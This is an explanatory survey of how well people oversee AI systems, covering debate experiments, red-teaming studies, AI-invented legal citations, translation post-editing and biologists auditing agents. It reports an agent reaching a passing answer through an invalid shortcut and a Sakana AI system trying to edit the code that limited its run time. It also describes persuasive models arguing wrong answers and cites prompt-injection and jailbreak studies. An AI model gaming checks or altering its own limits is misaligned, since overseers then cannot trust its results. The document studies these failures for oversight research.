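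Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. The judge needs to follow only one line of the argument, because a perfect debater would have chosen another line if it led to a win. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. The mathematics doesn't show that debate works with people, because real debaters miss arguments and real judges misunderstand them.

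Researchers test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. They assign the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the adviser argues for whichever it is given. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a worst case of RLHF, where a model learns to convince raters whether or not it is right.

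### Two experiments with human judges

Michael and colleagues had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to difficult questions about science fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, but debaters and consultants could, and could show the judges short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters, included 12 members of New York University's debating team and six members of the research team. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The researchers showed them the right answer after each session so that they could learn from their mistakes.

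Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories but had AI models do all the arguing. They recruited 30 judges from outside the project, trained them and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and explained their decisions well. They didn't select for accuracy, since nobody would know the right answers in real use. The judges practised for five weeks and then judged 47 questions each without feedback.

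| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Judges in the second experiment who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so even consultancy helped. Debate helped more than consultancy in both experiments, except when GPT-4 argued in the first. GPT-4 debated poorly, often repeating quotations and seldom answering its opponent's points. These models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about any model in use today.

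The difference between the two experiments can't be attributed to the judges' training, because the debaters and the selection of questions also differed. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback during the test to reduce learning effects. This made the comparison of debate and consultancy cleaner, but it also removed the improvement with practice that could have shown whether judges were learning how the models mislead people.

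Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, which offers a rough clue about whether practice helps judges. If months of judging had made people better at catching liars in general, that should have helped them in consultancy, but they still did worse there than in debates. Perhaps practice helped little, or it taught skills that work only when a second debater is present. This evidence is weak because the group of participants also changed over those months.

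Judges differed a good deal in skill. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right. A judge of average accuracy would do that about once in 500 attempts, although a perfect record is less surprising when the researchers pick out the best two afterwards. Knowing the stories better can't explain the difference in skill, because no judge had read them. Better judges may have known more about how debaters mislead people, particularly as they had been debaters themselves, but they may also have just read more carefully.

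The judges' mistakes suggest that careful reading mattered a lot. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that judges got wrong and often found more than one cause. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply. Requiring judges to wait for another round would prevent some of these mistakes without teaching them anything about AI.

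### Spotting a bad liar

The consultancy sessions with GPT-4 come closer to showing that judges can make use of a model's failure patterns. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Humans arguing for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 in clumsy lies, or got it to supply good arguments for the other side, and concluded that it was defending the wrong answer. The judges knew nothing about the story, so they would have been relying on the model's behaviour rather than checking its claims.

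If so, the judges were relying on a weakness that a better model may not have. Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This mainly helped consultants defending wrong answers, and an AI judge's accuracy fell. In debates, more persuasive models made the AI judge more accurate, because the honest debater gained more than the dishonest one. Adding a second debater may therefore protect judges for longer than knowing how one model lies, although this part of the experiment had no human judges.

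Software can also partly replace knowledge of how AIs tend to fail. In both experiments, it marked genuine quotations, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only those, so judges didn't need to know how often models invent quotations. But the software couldn't show when a consultant had left something out. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Teaching judges what consultants tend to leave out might have helped in those cases.

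Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving such a lesson to a random half of the judges. In both published experiments, researchers varied the form of the argument but did not control what the judges knew about the debaters.

### Whether people can learn to judge

In 2019, before language models could debate well enough to test, Irving and Askell argued that nobody could settle by reasoning alone whether people are good enough judges of debates. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who changes their mind when someone points out a bias would get better answers than they could reach alone, but if a judge prefers arguments that flatter the bias, debaters would win by making those arguments. Debate might then work well for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell called this an intuition and proposed that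 social scientists measure where people fall relative to that level.

Irving and Askell took some hope from research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, who predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or two. Irving and Askell suggested looking for "superjudges" in the same way. The two best judges in the later debates might be candidates, but 36 debates are far too few to tell.

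Irving and Askell also distinguish the ability to judge from knowledge of the subject, noting that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Skill at evaluating arguments might carry over to new subjects where expertise doesn't. It would be a fourth kind of competence for an overseer, besides domain mastery, knowledge of failure patterns and general AI literacy. This complicates any experiment on practice, because judges who improve may be getting better at weighing arguments in general rather than learning about the model. Testing them with a different model would help separate the two, since skill at weighing arguments should carry over better than knowledge specific to the first model.

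The form of the debate can matter as much as the judge. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. Khan and colleagues later tested judges' questions more rigorously and found no effect on accuracy. However, their debates were about short stories, and the questions debated were probably harder to misunderstand than one about complexity classes.

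### When the model is usually right

Consultants in these experiments were wrong half the time, so judges had good reason to be suspicious. Most models in use are right much more often. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of simple oversight methods in which evaluators had only general AI literacy, in that they knew only that the model was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe, so an overseer who expects an answer to be right may read it looking for reasons to agree.

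Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should have to beat simply accepting whatever the model says. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model is right a share *a* of the time. The overseer rejects a share *d* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. Accepting everything gives an accuracy of *a*, while checking gives *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*. Checking is therefore better only if

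*d* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges rejected 60% of wrong answers. If half the consultants were honest, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they also rejected about 12% of right answers. They were therefore about five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and would do better than accepting every answer only if the consultant were right less than 83% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Judges who knew the model was that good would reject fewer answers of both kinds, but they would still have to be much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

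Knowing a model's failure patterns could help here even if it doesn't improve anyone's judgement of a single answer. Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time on one type of question. The ratio then only has to exceed 1.5, and the judges from the consultancies would raise accuracy on those questions from 60% to about 77%. They could accept the model's answers to all other questions. Someone would have to tell the judges which questions were of this type, and they would need a consultant's help or other evidence to judge the answers, but they wouldn't need to master the subject.

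Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from earlier work that was more optimistic about simple methods. They found that evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The same could be true of Bowman and colleagues' exam results. People and the assistant each got about 57% of the questions right on their own. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on 82% of the questions, which is more than the 75% they scored as a team. Participants could have reached that score largely by relying on their own knowledge where they had it and on the assistant elsewhere, a strategy that stops helping once a model knows everything its overseer knows.

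Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the plot, but overseers often have one about the question at hand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested the effect of prior beliefs using claims about COVID-19 and judges from Prolific who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy in both groups, although judges with mainstream views benefited more. When those judges started wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate, so a single persuasive adviser can apparently make people surer of a mistake they already believed.

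Like the earlier experiments, this one compared two ways of presenting arguments. Participants judged fewer than nine debates each on average, so they had little chance to learn the debaters' habits. A judge who knew the debaters' weaknesses might have done better with either way of presenting arguments.

### When nobody has mastery

All these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answer, even if the judge doesn't. That is how the researchers can tell that debate beat consultancy. Irving and Askell point out that some questions need more areas of expertise than any one person has, and that sufficiently advanced AI may deal with questions beyond any human's expertise. Nobody could then grade the non-experts' work, so sandwiching could no longer show whether an oversight method worked.

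Failure patterns are also harder to learn when no answers are available. Bowman and colleagues' participants could check their ideas about the assistant because they saw the right answer after every question. Without answers, overseers would have to learn a model's weaknesses on questions people can still check and assume that those weaknesses carry over to harder ones. Sometimes they will. For example, an assistant that gives in to a mistaken user on easy questions may well do so on hard ones. But at the limits of human knowledge, a model might make kinds of errors that never appear in easier work.

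Overseers can still look for contradictions, and debate is partly a systematic search for them. But Michael and colleagues describe a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in earlier debates about physics. A dishonest debater could build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could say which step contained the mistake. To a judge, this may look just like a long honest argument. Michael and colleagues didn't find this a serious problem in their own debates, but those were about short stories, which rarely require long chains of reasoning.

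A judge in that position can at least decline to decide. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, judges were right in 94% of the decisions they made with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions debated. Declining helps only if judges know when they are unsure, and the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were overconfident when they felt most certain.

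Developers already rely on AI models to monitor other AI models, since people can't follow everything an agent does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. In December 2026 it published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which examines how easily a monitor can catch an agent doing something undesirable by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

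This finding concerns oversight mostly done by other models, so it doesn't measure how well people judge. But people learn a model's failure patterns from failures that somebody has caught. If more failures go unnoticed, overseers will learn mainly about the kinds that are easy to catch.

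## What red-teaming records show about who finds failures

Red-teamers look for the failures that other overseers miss. A doctor reviewing an AI-written report already has output to check, but a red-teamer must first decide what to ask, so knowing where the model is weak matters from the start.

The simple model of checking suggests how much the choice of questions can matter. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 questions overall, but to 1 in 5 questions about medicine doses for small children. Someone with time for 50 questions will get 0.05 harmful answers on average by asking at random, and 10 by asking only about children's doses, which is 200 times as many. If mastery of medicine raises the share of harmful answers a person recognises from 50% to 90%, that person will find only 1.8 times as many. These numbers are invented, but red-teamers can ask anything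 a user might ask, so the chance of failure varies far more between their options than between the 20 claims in a report.

Red-teamers who haven't mastered the subject, though, may not recognise the failures they find. Someone who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one could get ten harmful answers and report none of them. A paediatrician who knows nothing about chatbots might also think to ask about children's doses, much as a lawyer knows to check citations.

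### Differences between individuals

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, analysed 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say something harmful. The researchers estimated how effective each worker was and found that some were much better than others.

The researchers couldn't say why. They didn't know what subjects the workers had mastered, and they couldn't link workers' backgrounds to their results because the background survey was anonymous. They measured effectiveness with a model trained on the workers' judgements of which answers were more harmful, so a worker who provoked a failure only a chemist would recognise might have received a low score for it.

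About 50 of the workers made around 80% of the attempts, but making many attempts doesn't mean the attempts were good. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some produced many near-identical attempts without much thought about whether they were useful.

The crowd also missed some successful types of attack, which Anthropic's staff found while testing the models informally. The staff presumably knew more about the models' weaknesses, though they may also have had more time and better reasons to be inventive. Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attempts to get harmful code out of the models, even though the models had learned from code as well as text. They thought that more domain experts might have tried, which suggests that this gap reflects a lack of subject knowledge rather than knowledge of the model.

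Judging success was difficult too. When workers asked about weapons or illegal drugs, the researchers weren't sure they knew enough to tell whether the answer was dangerous. Workers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful. Three reviewers then read 1,000 of these attempts, and agreement between them and the original worker was low, with a kappa of 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 for a verdict of success or failure. Other judges might have found a quite different success rate in the same conversations.

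### Finding a failure and judging it

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) measured separately who provokes failures and who recognises them. In its 8,360 conversations, 225 red-teamers tried to make a chatbot break a rule. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. The researchers planned for members of the targeted group to make half of these attempts. They also compared annotators who belonged to the group with annotators who didn't.

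| What the researchers measured | Members of the targeted group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers who made the chatbot break any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Red-teamers who made it break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Annotators who thought it had broken the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Annotators who thought it had broken the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference on hate speech was statistically significant. Group members weren't clearly better at provoking failures, but they differed from other annotators in what they considered a failure. They were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while other annotators seemed more likely to object when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's prejudiced remark.

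Such judgements have no answer key, so the higher figure doesn't prove that members were more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the better claim to judge it. Experience of prejudice also differs from mastery of medicine. The project had medical professionals annotate the medical conversations, but it compared matched and unmatched annotators only for demographic groups.

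The first two rows of the table also show that the result depends on how success is defined. Members of the group did slightly better than other people if breaking any rule counts, and slightly worse if only breaking the assigned rule counts.

### Teams of doctors and engineers

If finding failures and judging them take different knowledge, a team that has both should do well. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop for 80 people, including doctors, students and engineers, with at least one clinical expert and one computing expert at every table. The participants wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers gave to four versions of ChatGPT.

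Of the 1,504 answers, 20.1% were inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or because they mishandled private information. The prompts described realistic situations, but participants wrote them to expose weaknesses, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often a doctor would get a bad answer in ordinary use.

Chang and colleagues observed that people with medical backgrounds contributed clinical situations, including ethically difficult ones, while technical participants knew ways to test the limits of a model. This is consistent with the two kinds of knowledge complementing each other. But Chang and colleagues didn't break the failures down by who found them, and they had no groups of only doctors or only engineers to compare with the mixed ones.

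Some failures took medical knowledge to recognise. In one case, ChatGPT ruled out a type of heart attack because a recording of the patient's heart didn't show the usual sign, but a reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear. Other failures mostly took patience to find. For its advice on a patient's joint pain, ChatGPT cited three real papers, but none supported the advice and one was about treating depression. The reviewers who made the final judgements were medical students, so they may have missed errors that a specialist would have seen.

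*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, credits teams that mix several professions with finding a wider range of weaknesses. To test this, researchers would have to compare a mixed team's results with the pooled results of single-profession teams. Suppose a team of doctors finds 12 kinds of failure and a team of engineers finds 15, with 5 in common, for a total of 22. A mixed team does better only if it finds more than 22 in the same number of hours. It might, because an engineer can immediately adapt a case that a doctor suggests, but its members could also lose time explaining things to each other.

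Taking part may itself teach doctors where a model fails. Chang and colleagues suggest that a doctor who attended would now check doses and calculations more carefully, although they didn't test this. These lessons may not last, because different versions of a model can fail on different prompts. GPT-3.5 answered 279 of the prompts appropriately, but 81 of these (29%) got an inappropriate answer from at least one of the three later versions. Of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 answered inappropriately, only 12 got inappropriate answers from all three later versions too. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

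### Whom companies recruit

Companies' documents describe recruiting both subject-matter experts and red-teamers, often for different jobs. In 2023, OpenAI invited experts from various fields to join a network of outside red-teamers. Its more recent *Strengthening safety with external testing* distinguishes subject-matter experts, who question a model directly and report on its abilities through surveys, from red-teamers, who try to defeat particular safeguards. OpenAI also uses AI models for some testing, and according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, outside experts contribute to both the manual and the automated work.

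Anthropic looked for experienced testers to find out whether people could get past a new safeguard. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it invited 405 people and asked whether they were newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn a living by reporting weaknesses. Most said they had done this kind of testing before.

These documents describe whom the companies recruited, but they don't show that other people would have done worse. It still seems sensible to ask a biologist whether a model's answers about biology are dangerous and a bug-bounty hunter whether its safeguards can be bypassed.

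Researchers disagree somewhat about who is missing from red teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI systems fail in ways ordinary software doesn't, so security teams need to add people who know how to test AI. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) wanted experts from different fields to supply the starting problems for automated testing tools. *Reality Check* (2025) argues for including members of the public with no testing expertise, who may run into failures in their own language or culture that experts wouldn't think to look for. All three could be right, since each concerns a different kind of failure.

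### Why success rates are hard to compare

Exercises that used specialists are hard to compare with exercises that used experienced testers, because the labels don't reliably separate the two. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 of which involved human red-teamers. They list nine exercises under domain experts and four under expert red-teamers, with one exercise on both lists. The domain-expert list includes *Constitutional Classifiers*, even though its recruits were mostly people with experience of defeating safeguards.

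The exercises also gave people different instructions. Ganguli and colleagues gave open-ended instructions to encourage creativity, while the STAR project told each person which rule to attack and what sort of user to imitate. To see how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues gave the same AI attacker 45 versions and recorded the results of 22,500 attacks. The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions named a risk very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. It also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm.

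People may not respond to instructions as an AI attacker does, and because all 45 versions came from five originals, it is hard to separate the effects of individual features. Still, the attacker's skill was the same throughout. If organisers give doctors a narrow medical brief and bug-bounty hunters a broad one, a difference in their success rates could come from the brief.

Contests add another problem, because people choose whether to take part and when to give up. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest with 504 registered participants, of whom only 217 were active. About a third of the active participants completed all 11 challenges, or roughly 14% of everyone who registered, so the task can look fairly easy or very hard depending on which group is counted. The paper suggests that experienced testers solved their first challenge quickly and newcomers slowly, but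 its evidence for who was experienced is the solving times themselves.

In a larger public competition to mislead AI agents, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found signs that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants could choose their targets and try attacks that had worked on one model against others. The success rate stayed about the same throughout. One might expect it to rise if participants were learning the models' weaknesses, but perhaps the easy targets ran out as people improved, or newcomers kept joining.

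### Failures that everyone already knows

Experienced testers may owe some of their success to failures that other people discovered. A tester who reuses known weaknesses can succeed 40 times in an afternoon and teach the developer nothing, while a nurse who succeeds three times may have found something new. Counting successful attempts would rank the tester far ahead. Counting new kinds of failure would be fairer to the nurse, although testing for known weaknesses is still useful after an update, to check whether the developer has fixed them.

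Red-teamers may also overlook the failures that ordinary users complain about. Weidinger and colleagues used software to sort conversations into 20 topics. They used three red-teaming samples (STAR, Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, and a public contest in 2023) and a sample from real users who had flagged a chatbot's answer as bad. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but at most 1.3% of any red-teaming sample. The users were talking to a different system, the red-teamers were looking for serious harms rather than poor advice, and the sorting may partly reflect how people write. But someone who learned a model's failure patterns only from red-teaming records would know little about the mistakes that bothered these users most.

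The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a risk isn't necessarily low just because a red team found no sign of it. Comparing two teams' findings can give a rough idea of how much they missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. In the earlier example, the engineers found 15 kinds of failure, including 5 of the doctors' 12. If the engineers were equally likely to find any kind, their 15 would be about 5/12 of the total, making the total about 36. The two teams found 22 of those, so about 14 would remain unfound.

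The estimate is too low if both teams tend to look in the same places. Suppose two teams of experienced testers also find 12 and 15 kinds of failure, but have 10 in common because they started from the same known weaknesses. The same calculation gives a total of 18, of which they have found 17. The developer would conclude that the search was nearly complete, even though both teams had searched the same small area.

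## Working practice and legal requirements

Judges sometimes explain in public rulings how an AI's mistake ended up in a lawyer's court filing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects these rulings in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. Most concern citations of court cases that don't exist. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

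### Five false citations in Alabama

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama traced how one such mistake got through a law firm. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing the former head of Alabama's prison system. The defendant's lawyers filed two motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath. Johnson's lawyers looked up the citations and found that five were false. One was to a supposed 2021 ruling, *Kelley v. City of Birmingham*, but the only case of that name they could find was from 1939 and dealt with a traffic offence.

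A partner at the firm had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and pasted them in without looking them up. The lawyer who had drafted the motions checked the partner's additions for grammar and typing errors, then filed them. The head of the group didn't read the first motion. He skimmed the second on a Sunday night, concentrating on the facts and headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes.

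In June 2023 the firm had warned all its lawyers by email that a language model's output can look perfectly researched but be completely wrong. The firm required lawyers to get written permission to use such tools for research and to check the results fully. The partner admitted that he knew about the restrictions and had ignored them.

The other two lawyers didn't know that anyone had used AI. Learning how ChatGPT fails would not have made them suspicious of these citations, because they thought the citations came from a senior colleague, who normally took them from earlier briefs. Overseers can use what they know about a model's failures only if they know which parts of a document the model wrote.

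The lawyers also knew the law. The firm pointed out that the legal points in the motions were correct, as the corrected versions showed. The court called this pure luck and disregarded it, because leniency would tempt other lawyers who felt sure of their conclusions to use AI without checking. The lawyers' mastery may even have made checking seem less necessary, since a lawyer who knows that a rule exists has little reason to doubt a case that supports it.

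The court said that even a spot check would have exposed the problem. It publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. An outside firm had meanwhile checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings involving the law firm's lawyers in the case and found no other invented ones. Spot checks of the group's earlier work would have found none either, which may explain how the lawyers got out of the habit of checking.

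### Whether the lawyers knew

Some lawyers say they didn't know that an AI could invent a case. One of the two lawyers fined in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example, told the court this in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In 2025 a lawyer in a bankruptcy case made the same claim and disputed that the problem was well known in the profession. The judge ordered him and a senior colleague to attend a course on the dangers of AI, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A lawyer with about 40 years' experience told the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina that he hadn't checked his citations because he was in a hurry and had a naïve understanding of the technology.

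If these accounts are true, long experience of the law didn't teach those lawyers what they needed to know about AI. But a lawyer facing punishment has good reason to plead ignorance. Other lawyers in Charlotin's database most often blamed their assistants, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. They also cited computer problems, family emergencies, carelessness and pressure to take on more work.

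Some lawyers clearly knew that AI can invent cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes one whom the Alabama Supreme Court punished in April 2026. After learning that he had cited an invented case, he promised not to do it again, but he cited more invented cases at the end of the next sentence.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, had similar trouble as an organisation. It put two non-existent cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal, and a second lawyer copied them into another document. The Law Gazette reports that the CPS explained the error in a letter of 3 March 2026 and carried out a full internal review. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS called human failure to check the "operative cause", even if the false cases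 had come from an AI.

Seven weeks after that letter, another CPS prosecutor relied on a non-existent case when she decided to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) says the case apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, though this is a newspaper's account, not a court finding. If it is right, she may have known that chatbots invent cases but not realised that she was reading AI-generated text.

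In an experiment at Boston University, also described by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students who had the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check them, but the warning about maths made no significant difference. Some students already trusted ChatGPT's maths, and some said they had run out of time.

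Invented citations are one of the simplest AI failures to learn about, and the check for them predates AI. When a California lawyer argued in 2025 that he hadn't known AI could invent citations, the appeals court replied that lawyers must read the cases they cite, according to a summary by the Texas prosecutors' association TDCAA (2025). A lawyer who follows that rule will catch every invented case without knowing anything about AI.

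Invented citations are therefore weak evidence that overseers need to know how AI tends to fail. Other legal errors might be better evidence. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that an AI's mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. Looking up the citations won't reveal a bad argument supported by real cases, but a lawyer who knows what kinds of bad arguments the model tends to make might find it sooner.

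### What the count leaves out

Charlotin's database mainly covers rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer deleted before filing, so it can't show what share of errors lawyers catch.

The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, especially since AI use seems to have grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But lawyers may have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about every false citation. The count can't separate these explanations, and it lags behind events because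 a case enters the database only after a ruling.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of confirmed and suspected British cases of AI hallucination. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures do not measure how often each group makes mistakes, so they do not show that legal training protects people.

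Suppose, using invented totals, that people representing themselves had used AI for 8,000 filings and lawyers for 2,000. The error rates would be 64/8,000, or 0.8%, for laypeople and 18/2,000, or 0.9%, for lawyers. If both groups had used AI for 5,000 filings, the laypeople's rate would be 1.3% and the lawyers' 0.4%. Judges and opposing lawyers may also check laypeople's citations more carefully, which would raise laypeople's share of the list even if they made no more mistakes.

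### Correcting machine translation

Checking a machine's work became a separate job in translation well before ChatGPT. Software produces a first version, and a person called a post-editor corrects it. In 2017 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 18587, which covers post-editing meant to match the quality of a human translation.

Under the standard, a post-editor should have a translator's skills, including command of both languages, research ability, and knowledge of the subject and the cultures involved. A person can qualify with a degree in translation, another degree and two years' professional experience, or five years' experience and no degree. Post-editors should also know in general how machine translation works and what errors it commonly makes, and be able to judge when translating a passage from scratch would be quicker.

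These extra requirements fall between general AI literacy and failure-pattern knowledge. A post-editor has to know what machine translation tends to get wrong, but not where the particular system they are using goes wrong. The standard shows that people in the industry thought translation skill wasn't enough, but it is a professional agreement about good practice, not an experimental result.

Research on whether experienced translators make better post-editors is mixed. Guerberof Arenas (2014), in *The Role of Professional Experience in Post-editing from a Quality and Productivity Perspective*, tested 24 translators. The more experienced ones weren't significantly faster, but they left fewer errors. Moorkens and O'Brien (2015), in *Post-editing Evaluations*, compared professionals with students. The professionals worked faster but were more negative about machine translation.

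Someone who has translated for fifteen years knows the languages better than a student does, and has probably also seen more bad machine translation. Neither study separates these two effects of experience.

The errors also changed with the technology. Older systems often produced clumsy sentences that made the mistake noticeable. *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared students correcting a newer system's output with students who had corrected an older system's version of the same text. The newer output needed less editing, but its errors looked more like human errors and the students found them harder to correct. A post-editor who had learned to look for awkward phrasing would now miss mistakes in sentences that read well.

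Unlike many other overseers, post-editors can compare every sentence with the original text. Knowing which errors the system tends to make may therefore do more to save them time than to help them find errors they would otherwise miss.

### Biologists checking AI agents

An agent that analyses data is harder to check, because a correct result can come from a bad method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists set the tasks, run the agents and examine both the results and the records of how the agents got them.

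Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices. In post-hoc auditing, people wait until an agent has finished and then reconstruct what it did. In real-time monitoring, they watch the agent and step in while it works. In steering, they give the agent instructions and limits before it starts.

One task showed why auditing matters. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

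The scientists had to know how their field analyses such data to see that this was wrong. It also helped to know that an agent can get an acceptable number with an invalid method, since that is a reason to examine the method even when the answer looks right. Passi and Singh mention a similar case at the company Sakana AI, where an automated research system ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to change the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

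Auditing every step takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a fairly simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. An overseer who knew which steps usually go wrong could read those first.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described a quick check for real-time monitoring on a different task. The agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so Ryo plotted their positions and checked that the two lines rose and fell in turn. If they didn't, the analysis had already gone wrong. This check requires knowledge of how flies walk, but not of AI.

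But the plot can look fine when the analysis is wrong. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs and the plot still shows the legs alternating. A biologist would have to know about this mistake to look for it, and that knowledge comes from programming. People make the same mistake, so an experienced programmer might predict it without having studied the agent.

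Steering the agent required the scientists to predict how it would respond to instructions. The team argued over whether to give it only the goal and the data or to spell out much of the method as well. Ryo expected the shorter instructions to make the agent explore more and produce more text. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the shorter instructions, and the longer ones made it produce more text and cost more to run. Ryo's knowledge of biology had not enabled him to predict how the agent would behave, and he found out by testing it.

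Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Overseers need to know what the system can do, how it works, where its limits are and how it fails. They must also be able to see and interpret its steps, restrict what it may do, and intervene before a small error grows. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. These components resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but none covers the overseer's motivation to reduce the risk. This omission may be important, since the Alabama court blamed the lawyers in its case largely for indifference.

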